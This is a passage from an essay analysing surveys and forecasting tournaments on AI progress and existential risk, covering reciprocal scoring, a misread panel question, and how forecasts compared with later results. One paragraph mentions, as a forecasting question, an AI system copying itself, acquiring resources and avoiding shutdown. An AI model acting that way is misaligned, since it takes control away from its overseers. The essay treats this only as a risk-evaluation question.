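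Some participants also recalled that people were putting in less effort by the time superforecasters and experts met, and one doubted that comment threads suited such a complicated subject. Other critics suspected that many participants had never properly engaged with the arguments about AI.

The institute's later project with 22 people tested this suspicion (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, participants read, made forecasts, and held discussions online and by video call. The 11 concerned participants were all subject experts, referred by staff of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the Effective Altruism community. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80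 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Participants estimated the probability of an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to events outside the project, namely the attention that policymakers and the public had paid to AI risk since the release of GPT-4.

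Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, which Rosenberg and colleagues count as moderate evidence that misunderstanding didn't cause the disagreement. They also looked for a near-term "crux", a question whose answer by 2030 would substantially change people's views about 2100. As an example of a good crux, suppose a concerned person puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance that a reassuring event happens by 2030. If it happens, the person's estimate drops to 6.2%. If it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%, because its absence is mildly bad news. The average of the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is still 25%, as consistent beliefs require.

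For at least half the participants in each group, the project found a question about as informative as this one. But a question can be informative to both sides without bringing them closer to agreement. One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if an evaluator found this, and the concerned group would become less worried if none did. Even so, learning the answer is expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair from opposite sides only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

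Both groups expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

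Rosenberg and colleagues trace some of this disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group began from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans reached them. It is hard to say which precedent fits AI better, and a survey median doesn't settle it, because if the starting point determines the answer, the median mostly reflects how many respondents hold each one.

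The combined forecast therefore depends heavily on who was recruited. The sceptics' final median was 0.12% and the concerned participants' was 20%. Averaging the two gives about 10%, which represents neither group's view. The average would have been about 5% if the project had recruited three sceptics for every concerned participant. Recruitment also affects the average of any panel that mixes experts and superforecasters, though to a lesser degree.

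For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because a change of mind among trusted peers would signal important new evidence, though deference is another possibility. Either way, people who take cues from the same peers will tend to revise their forecasts together and share their peers' errors, which makes their errors less independent.

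### Scoring a forecast that nobody can check

Rewards for accuracy work best when the answer arrives soon. *Improving judgments of existential risk* argues for a new generation of tournaments that hold forecasters strictly accountable for short-term accuracy but also test ways to advance long-term debates, which tend to stall because there is no reliable way to weigh conflicting claims. One such method is intersubjective resolution, which scores a forecast against a panel's judgment instead of the event itself.

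The XPT used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters. They scored higher the closer their predictions were to those forecasts. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10% and predicts that the experts' median will be 4%. If the median is 3%, the prediction is off by one percentage point, and the person's own 10% forecast does not affect the score.

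Reciprocal scoring rewards participants for predicting each other's conclusions, in the hope of encouraging careful thought. If the others are studying the evidence, anyone who wants to predict their conclusions has to study it too. Hadshar cites evidence that people who score well this way also tend to forecast short-run events accurately, but nobody knows whether this extends to events decades away.

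The weakness is clear from the incentive itself. Let x be a person's prediction and m the panel's median, and suppose the penalty is the squared miss:

penalty = (x − m)²

Participants minimise their expected penalty by predicting their expected value of m. The actual risk affects this prediction only to the extent that it affects the panel. Suppose the evidence supports 0.5%, but a misleading question has led the panel to a median of 5%. A participant who recognises the error and predicts 0.5% is penalised, while one who predicts 5% gets a perfect score. If the institute then gives high scorers more weight, it favours the people who best anticipated the shared error. If participants also adjust their own forecasts towards what they expect others to say, their answers become more similar but no more accurate.

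The XPT's results show that reciprocal scores are hard to interpret. Among both experts and superforecasters, people with high scores gave lower estimates of risk.

| Median chance of AI extinction by 2100 | Everyone in the group | Top fifth by reciprocal score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% (88 people) | 0.088% (16 people) |
| AI experts | 3% (29 people) | 0.24% (5 people) |

If reciprocal scores indicate good judgment, these figures are a reason to think the risk is lower than either group's median. But the superforecasters scored better than the experts overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may just know each other well.

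The overestimates Karger and colleagues found would have a similar effect. A person who believes the risk is 30% may assume other experts estimate 15%, while a person who believes it is 1% may guess 3%. The second person will score better against a median of 3%, whatever the real risk is. Five experts are also too few to support a strong conclusion.

Some intersubjective questions avoid part of this problem by asking a panel to judge after the event. A jury in 2040 will know things that no panel could have known in 2022, so predicting its verdict requires predicting the world as well as the jurors. The verdict still depends partly on the judges' own standards. One XPT question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting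 tournament?*, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A forecaster could expect very capable AI by 2030 and still answer 1% if they thought Bostrom would want more before calling it AGI. Panels also can't judge human extinction after the event, because no one would be alive to serve on them.

### A panel that answers every month

LEAP began in June 2025 and is due to run for three years. Its first report lists 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the institute weights to match the US population. The organisers sought out prominent people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited scientists and staff of leading AI companies.

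Because the panel answers repeatedly, the institute can follow the same people over time. ESPAI's editions can be compared only as groups, so a change in the average could come from different people responding. But repeating a survey does not add independent judges, and if 339 people share an error, they can repeat it in every wave.

In the first wave of LEAP, panelists forecast how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute asked again in Wave 8, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose almost twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between the groups. In the XPT, the groups were about as far apart after months of debate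 as before. The LEAP forecasts are about AI's importance, not its danger, but they suggest that nine months of AI progress may do more than debate to bring such groups together.

Wave 8 also asked about AGI, defined as AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at mental work for at most five times the cost of human labour. Panelists gave the chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. Panelists also gave the year this would happen, assuming it happens before 2100. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Under the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

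Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100 makes the dates look earlier than an unconditional forecast would. Suppose one person held all the experts' median views. With an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100, the overall chance that it arrives by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. That is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 (50%) and 2065 (75%), so the year is about 2057.

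ESPAI's 2047 doesn't rely on such an assumption, so 2057 is the fairer comparison. LEAP's date is later even though its panelists answered two and a half years after ESPAI's respondents and its definition excludes physical work. Part of the difference may come from the intersubjective resolution. Half the panel must agree that AGI exists, so any disagreement about the definition would push the date past the technology's arrival. ESPAI's results show that changing the definition can move a date substantially, so the gap is not good evidence that either group is more cautious about AI.

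In Wave 9, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI catastrophe with the same death toll as in the XPT. It asked panelists for probabilities conditional on slow or rapid AI progress by 2030, rather than for one overall probability. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

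| Experts' median chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The AI experts in the XPT gave 12% by 2100 without assuming any particular rate of progress, which is more than LEAP's experts gave even for rapid progress. AI advanced a great deal between the two, so the later figure would not obviously be lower. But the two groups were quite different. The XPT's figure came from 30 AI experts who had volunteered for months of work on existential risk, while LEAP's panel includes many economists and policy specialists and covers many subjects besides risk.

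In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause by 2100, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share was about 30%. Faster progress alone may not explain the fivefold difference between the two scenarios, because the forecasts include whatever else panelists expect to accompany rapid progress, which might include weaker regulation or a more intense race between countries.

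Wave 10, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, was about the benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026) reports that the median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and 85 if it is slow. Experts expected 500,000 annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 with rapid progress, and 1.65 million with slow progress. They expected global life satisfaction to barely change in either scenario. Asking about both benefits and dangers partly answers critics who think a survey full of questions about catastrophe makes catastrophe seem more likely, although panelists still answered the risk questions in a wave devoted to risk.

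Panelists also write down their reasons, which can change what a median appears to mean. In an earlier wave, the institute asked when AI would beat a group of superforecasters' 2024 results on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. The superforecasters gave the earliest median year, 2028, against the experts' 2030, and the institute's summary called them the most "bullish" group. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment objects that many of them expected an early win because of how the test works. It has many questions about weather, sport and finance, where AI has better access to data, and it evaluates many AI systems, so one may pass by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in this reading, but the objections come from the panelists' own explanations, without which their doubts about the test would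 have looked like confidence in AI.

### The dispute over the 23%

LEAP's first report led to a dispute about what one of its main numbers meant. The original version of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, from 10 November 2025, said that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely resemble a "rapid" scenario, and a 28% chance for the "slow" scenario. It contrasted the 23% figure with predictions from the heads of AI companies of human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029.

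Critics on an online forum noticed that panelists had to predict what percentage of LEAP's members would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for AI progress, rather than how likely each scenario was. An expected share of votes can be very different from a probability. For example, a pollster may expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote and be almost certain that the candidate will win.

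To convert one into the other, we need to know how the panel would vote in each possible future. Let p be a person's probability of rapid progress, a the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and b the share that would choose it anyway if progress isn't. The expected share is:

expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

The same expected share of 23% can then reflect very different beliefs about AI.

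| Would choose "rapid" if progress is rapid (a) | Would choose "rapid" if it is not (b) | Implied chance of rapid progress (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 80% | 20% | 5% |

The original wording is right only in the top row, where everyone on the panel recognises what has happened. The expected share is the best answer only if the scoring rule penalises squared errors, as LEAP's does. If the rule penalised absolute errors, the person in the middle row should answer 10%, the share in the more likely future.

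Probably few panelists worked any of this out. The scenarios took up more than three pages, and a superforecaster on the panel admitted giving a probability instead of a share. If many others did the same, the original 23% may be close to what they believed. But an average that mixes answers to two questions has no clear meaning, and the published figures do not show which question each panelist answered.

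The critics also objected to the scenarios. Panelists had to choose the best match among three, and even "slow" progress included AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. One critic put the chance of such progress by 2030 well below 1 in 1,000. A member of the institute's team replied that other people thought the slow scenario had already come true, and that "best matching" also covered even slower progress. AI's progress in software has since weakened the critic's case. In May 2026, METR reported that a model could complete tasks that take a person about three hours with 80% reliability. The broader objection still holds, because calling a demanding scenario "slow" could make it seem like the least that panelists should expect.

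The institute's staff defended asking experts to predict the panel's verdict. They argued that people in 2030 may well disagree about which scenario came true, and that a count of votes gives a definite answer the institute can use for scoring. They also trusted the panel's collective verdict more than any one expert's. Asking what the others will say separates a panelist's own opinion from the forecast, even if that panelist would call progress rapid whatever happened. One staff member added that the problem had no large effect on the results because each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence.

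By early December 2025, the institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. This wording matches the question, but it does not give the experts' own probability of that scenario, which most readers wanted. One of the critics suggested that future surveys ask panelists for their own probability of each scenario and then for a prediction of how the panel will vote. The institute could then score the predictions and still report what experts believe about AI.

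The episode also shows a limit of comparing groups who answer the same question. If experts, superforecasters and the public all misread the question, their answers could agree closely and still not measure what the researchers intended. ESPAI is better suited to catching such errors because it randomly assigns question wordings, but it gives respondents little reason to think for long, and nobody challenges their answers. The three projects therefore meet different conditions for crowd wisdom.

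| Condition | ESPAI | XPT | LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private answering | Yes, but the invitation links to earlier results | Only before the team stages | Yes, but panelists can read the published results of earlier waves |
| Range of expertise | Authors at six AI venues | Experts on AI, biological, nuclear, climate and general risks, plus superforecasters | Computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy specialists, plus superforecasters and the public |
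| Incentives | Flat $50 | Rewards for accuracy up to 2030, reciprocal scoring after that, and prizes for good reasons | Prizes for accuracy, with some questions scored by the panel's later votes |
| Discussion | None | Months of debate within and between groups | No team debate |
| Feedback on accuracy | None | None on the long-run questions | Planned |
| Wording checks | Several wordings, assigned at random | A separate experiment with the public on percentages and odds | Institute staff say tests are under way |

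## How the forecasts have fared so far

The outcomes of some forecasts from ESPAI, the XPT and LEAP are now known. Each outcome shows whether the individual answers fell on both sides of it and whether the group's median was closer to it than a typical member's answer. Several outcomes together also show whether a group repeatedly errs in the same direction, which is the most direct sign of a shared error.

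### The XPT's first 38 results

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, released in September 2025, covers the 38 of the 172 XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Participants made these forecasts shortly before ChatGPT launched. Four of the questions were about AI's results on difficult tests, and the institute gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

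| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress on all four questions. How surprising this is depends on how closely the questions are related. If each figure is the chance of at least as much progress as occurred, all four outcomes fell in the top 20.1% of what superforecasters expected. A well-calibrated group would see this about 1 time in 600 if the questions were unrelated, and 1 time in 5 if a single advance in language models decided all four. For the experts, the corresponding chances are 1 in 28 and more than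 2 in 5. The questions are clearly related, so the results show that the forecasts were too low, but not that the forecasters reasoned badly.

The experts came closer on all four, perhaps because they understood AI better. The climate questions suggest that they may have come closer because they expected more progress than the superforecasters did. They expected more progress on those questions too, but were further off because progress was slower than either group forecast. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

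Forecasters were too cautious about AI but too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture in the climate forecasts. A constant bias B toward caution about technology would not produce both errors. The error looks more like one that forecasters share on a particular subject and that changes direction between subjects, which is the kind that ρ measures. Assuming that everything arrives sooner than forecasters think would have improved the AI forecasts and made the climate forecasts worse.

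Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. As the theory of crowd wisdom predicts, the median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than an individual's forecast. The improvement was roughly one standard deviation, which on a bell curve is the difference between the middle of the group and about the 84th percentile.

The median forecasts of superforecasters and experts did less well against two mechanical rules, one assuming that nothing changes and the other extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Individual forecasters beat neither rule. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

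Crowds have done better on a larger and more varied set of questions. The EconoTimes article *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an October 2026 analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

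The institute had also hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose estimates of long-run risk to trust. It found no statistically significant correlation between participants' accuracy and their views on any of the risks, and all the correlations were close to zero. With 169 people, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.08, so a strong link would have been visible, but a weak one could have been missed because 38 questions measure skill imprecisely. If only half the variance in the scores reflects lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.2 will appear as about 0.14. People with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk, so these two ways of picking good forecasters support different conclusions.

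### ESPAI's mathematical milestones

ESPAI's respondents forecast when each of 39 tasks would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. In 2023, their combined forecast gave all but six of the tasks at least even odds of being feasible within ten years. They expected winning the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics contest, to be feasible in about ten years. In Grace and colleagues' plot of the 50% dates, which appears to be in date order, proving publishable theorems comes just before HLMI (2047) and solving a long-unsolved problem comes just after it.

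The Putnam milestone requires AI to do as well as the best human entrants. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about AI forecasting, notes that several AI systems got a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026. The Olympiad is not a direct test of the milestone, because it is for school students and the Putnam covers university mathematics. But AI systems now solve research problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and it would be very odd if they could not also match the best undergraduates.

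For the milestone on theorems, AI must "routinely and autonomously" prove results that top journals would publish, "including generating the theorems to prove". The evidence has built up quickly:

- In May 2026, OpenAI said that one of its models had autonomously solved a geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős in 1946, according to BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Model Autonomously Cracks 80-Year Math Problem, Shifting AI Research Stakes*.
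- In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. Independent mathematicians have verified the disproof, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports.
- By August, the mathematician Daniel Litt had conceded a bet, made the year before, about whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* tells the story.
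- In October, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, according to Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

That pace surely counts as routine, and at least some of the work was autonomous. Whether AI also generated the theorems is harder to judge, because the best-known results settle questions that people had already posed. There is at least one exception, a new result about the Riemann zeta function, a central object in the study of prime numbers, which Anthropic described in August. Claude came across it while attempting something else and offered to write it up. Planned Obsolescence also doubts that AI agents can explain their work well enough to write a publishable paper unaided. That doubt matters less for ESPAI's wording, which is about theorems, than for a bet about papers.

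### "Without more input from humans"

For the hardest mathematical milestone, AI is given a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and must solve one "without more input from humans". By November 2026, AI had helped solve two of the Millennium problems, but with different amounts of human help.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Millennium problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, presented a proof that it can, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof roughly 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

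OpenAI's staff gave the agents guidance as well as a list of problems. They gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. When a smaller group solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. They also switched to a better-trained version of the model and used another AI tool to pass the most useful ideas between groups. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance, so the run did not strictly meet ESPAI's condition.

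There is a good case for counting the milestone anyway. The follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own results, so the staff seem to have managed the work without supplying the mathematics. The ESPAI question is only whether a lab could do the task within a year of choosing to, and automating those management decisions looks much easier than proving the theorem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out that the proof relied heavily on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. But human mathematicians also build on published work, and "more input" most naturally means help given after the task has been set.

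The Euler regularity problem, a related problem about fluids without viscosity, may fit ESPAI's wording better. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours, and OpenAI describes giving guidance on Navier–Stokes but not on this problem. Erdős's geometry problem is another candidate. Neither is a Millennium problem, but ESPAI gave those only as examples.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is the most famous of these problems but fits the wording worst, because its proof is a joint achievement, which ESPAI's condition excludes. Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November 2026. In a statement quoted by Yates (2026) in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, he said he found it "working with Claude". MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) adds that Alpöge guided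 the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof takes up about 17 million lines of Lean, and two organisations that support Lean endorsed it the next day.

If the milestone was feasible by September 2026, it arrived more than twenty years before the date by which respondents gave it a 50% chance. On the strictest reading, it could still count as unmet, but only because of how OpenAI managed its agents.

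### LEAP's forecasts

LEAP's question about the Millennium problems is worded more loosely. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025 and asked for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one. Both the Navier–Stokes and the Riemann proofs qualify. LEAP's forecasts of benchmark scores also seem to have been too low.

| Experts' median forecast | Result so far |
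|---|---|
| 20% chance of a Millennium problem by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Solved in September 2026 |
| 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and 8 hours by 2030 | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |

The 60% comes from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* and the 20% from a news item by Aigazine. A 20% chance by the end of 2030, spread evenly over the period, is about 4% in the first year. OpenAI announced its proof within a year of the survey. Events with a 4% chance do happen, so this alone would not discredit the panel. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81% by 2040, so not every panelist expected a long wait. Some doubters had cited the two-year wait for the prize. If they were forecasting the award itself, they have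 not yet been proved wrong.

Their next forecast about mathematics was also too low. According to Williams, superforecasters in a later LEAP survey gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis came that November. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. If forecasters had fully updated after the first surprise, their next forecasts should not, on average, have been too low again, but two events are too few to show a pattern.

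The median expert's programming forecast was probably too low, but by less than GPT-5.2's score suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached in weeks the score that the median expert expected by the end of 2030. A reader replied that the test had only 15 problems in that round, of which GPT-5.2 solved five (33%). The previous leaders had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. With so few problems, the typical random error in GPT-5.2's score is about 12 percentage points.

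When LEAP asked experts in April 2026 to forecast METR's time horizon, the longest tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability took a skilled person an hour and a half. Before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at just over three hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was only slightly higher.

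The experts' two forecasts also imply a strangely sharp slowdown. An increase from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December is a factor of about 2.3 in eight months. An increase from 3.4 to 8 hours is nearly the same factor, yet the median expert expected it to take until 2030. Experts may have foreseen an obstacle, such as a shortage of computing power. Or they may have based the first forecast on the recent trend and the second on a general sense that progress is slow. Superforecasters expected 8 hours by 2028, which implies a milder slowdown.

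### Where progress has matched or missed expectations

A group of 413 people who forecast AI's progress during 2025 did much better. AI Digest, a website about AI, collected their predictions, and the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* compares the medians with the results. The medians were about right on benchmark scores, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how prominent AI would become in public opinion.

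These forecasters had some advantages over the XPT's. They were looking one year ahead instead of three, and two-thirds of them answered after OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored much better than its predecessors. They expected human-level AI early, with a median of 2030 for AI that beats people at every cognitive task. But those who expected it by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later, so we can't use benchmark accuracy to judge which group has the better date. The AI Futures Project's staff, several of whom ranked near the top, made their worst forecasts on benchmarks where they overestimated progress.

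Progress has also been uneven across tasks. Planned Obsolescence made ten predictions for 2026, giving an easier task in each of five areas an 80% chance and a harder one a 20% chance. By mid-August, mathematics was well ahead of the forecasts, games were a little ahead, and video and logistics were roughly on schedule. No AI agent had organised a wedding for 100 guests from start to finish, despite an obvious market for the service, but the forecast had given this only a 20% chance.

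Some physical tasks also appear to remain undone, despite the progress in mathematics. ESPAI asks about folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee, and about wiring a new house from a one-sentence description. Robots that fold clothes have not clearly matched the employee, and no robot has publicly wired a house this way. Respondents gave laundry a 50% chance by 2033 and expected the wiring later, so neither forecast has failed.

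AI Impacts first asked researchers about 18 of the tasks in 2016. By 2023, the forecast dates had moved later for 15 of them and earlier for three. The later respondents evidently thought the earlier ones had expected most of these tasks too soon, though the later group could have overcorrected.

### Why early arrivals can mislead

If researchers give an event a 50% chance of happening by 2045, it may already have happened early, but it can't count as late until after 2045. The long-range forecasts that have resolved so far will therefore mostly be for events that came early. Suppose a survey covered 100 milestones and its forecasts were perfectly calibrated, with a 10% chance of each by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2045. About ten milestones would have happened by now, all before their 50% dates. Someone who looked only at those ten would wrongly conclude that the forecasters' dates were decades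 too late.

A fair test also counts the milestones that have not happened. It adds up the probabilities that forecasters gave each milestone of happening by today's date, T, and compares the total with the number that did happen:

expected number by T = p₁(T) + p₂(T) + … + pₙ(T)

Suppose forecasters gave each of ESPAI's 39 tasks a 10% chance of being feasible by the end of 2026. They would expect 3.9 feasible tasks, so if 15 turned out to be feasible, they would have missed by about 11. If the tasks were unrelated, the count would typically vary by only 1.9, and chance could not explain the miss. If the outcomes had a correlation of 0.3, because the same advances make many tasks possible, the count would typically vary by 6.6, and bad luck could plausibly explain the miss.

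AI Impacts fits a curve to the forecasts for each task, so its data would allow this calculation with the real probabilities. Someone would first have to decide which tasks are feasible. ESPAI's definition also makes feasibility easier to prove than to rule out, because a public success proves it, but a task may lack one only because no lab has tried it.

Questions with fixed dates avoid the selection problem because they resolve on schedule however fast progress is. The XPT's benchmark questions and AI Digest's questions about 2025 have fixed dates, so they deserve more weight than the early proof of a famous theorem. LEAP's question about METR's horizon also has a fixed date, but it asks for the longest horizon achieved by the end of 2026. That number can only rise before the deadline, so we may see by May that a forecast was too low, but we can't tell whether one was too high until January.

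The choice of tasks adds another bias, which fixed dates do not remove. Planned Obsolescence notes that forecasters prefer milestones that are easy to specify, and that such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI. For example, it is easier to agree on whether a proof is valid than on whether a wedding was well organised. Forecasts may therefore have been further off on the tasks that people can score than on work in general.

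### From capabilities to risk

The evidence for a shared error is strongest for mathematics, coding and written tests. In 2022, experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on all four AI tests, so combining the two groups would not have removed the error. LEAP's newer forecasts also seem to be too low. AI Digest's results show that forecasters can avoid this error, at least when predicting one year ahead.

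HLMI requires AI to do every task, so its date depends on the slowest one. The 2047 forecast is therefore not necessarily too late by the same margin as the forecasts for the mathematical milestones. AI could solve a famous mathematical problem twenty years earlier than forecast and still take until 2047 to wire a house more cheaply than an electrician. But progress in mathematics and coding could also speed up robotics research, and physical tasks would then lag behind by less than today's gap suggests.

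Risk estimates depend on both the pace of progress and what happens once powerful AI exists. Suppose someone shares the LEAP experts' median estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 (10% with rapid progress, 2% with slow), ignores cases in between, and gives rapid progress a 20% chance. Their overall estimate is 3.6%. If the results so far persuade them to raise the chance of rapid progress to 50%, their overall estimate rises to 6%. Benchmark scores do not test the 10% and 2% estimates, which depend on whether people can control the systems and how governments respond.

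The absence of disasters so far is also a weak test of the risk forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 38 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance. If none happens, that outcome is only 1.4 times as likely under the second forecaster's figures as under the first's. Superforecasters did worse than experts on AI progress and gave lower estimates of extinction risk, but the XPT found no consistent link between short-run accuracy and views on risk, so their worse record does not show that their risk estimates are too low. The next set of XPT questions resolves in 2030, when the institute can look for a link in forecasts made eight years ahead.

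## What a survey median is evidence for

ESPAI's 5% figure has not yet been tested against any outcome, but some people already use it as an estimate of the risk, others as a report of what AI researchers believe, and others as a reason not to dismiss the danger. A flaw that makes the figure unsuitable for one of these uses may not affect another.

| Use of "the median researcher says 5%" | What has to hold | What does little harm |
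|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the risk | Little shared error, low error correlation, and some skill at judging such events | Individual quirks, which averaging removes |
| Report of belief | A representative sample, and questions that people understand as intended | Researchers all being wrong for the same reason |
| Reason not to dismiss the risk | Many worried researchers, whose worry reflects at least some evidence | An imprecise figure, or moderate bias in who answers |

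If every researcher had picked up the 5% figure from the same podcast, their thousands of answers would contain no more evidence about the risk than the podcast did. The median would still accurately report what researchers believed, because measuring belief doesn't require the answers to be independent.

ESPAI reports its respondents' beliefs fairly well. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace writes that the team had test respondents think aloud while answering, to learn how they understood the questions. In 2022 she also varied the affiliations and logos on the invitations, and the logos all got similar response rates. But the questions are still vague about the outcome. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part and later regretted it, complained to Scientific American that the survey's questions about extinction don't specify a mechanism. Margaret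 Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the six venues include no AI ethics conferences. The 5% therefore describes what researchers at those six venues write when asked for a percentage, which may differ from a settled belief.

The claim that nobody in AI is worried is much easier to test. In 2023, about 1,570 respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes of HLMI at least a 5% chance. The survey reached roughly 18,500 researchers, so even if everyone who ignored the invitation saw no danger, about 8% of those contacted would still hold that view. Whether others should share their worry depends on how much these respondents know, and people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median as the rest.

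### The argument against using the numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject the figure as an estimate. They have no objection to forecasting as research or for private decisions. Their argument is about governments, and it goes roughly as follows:

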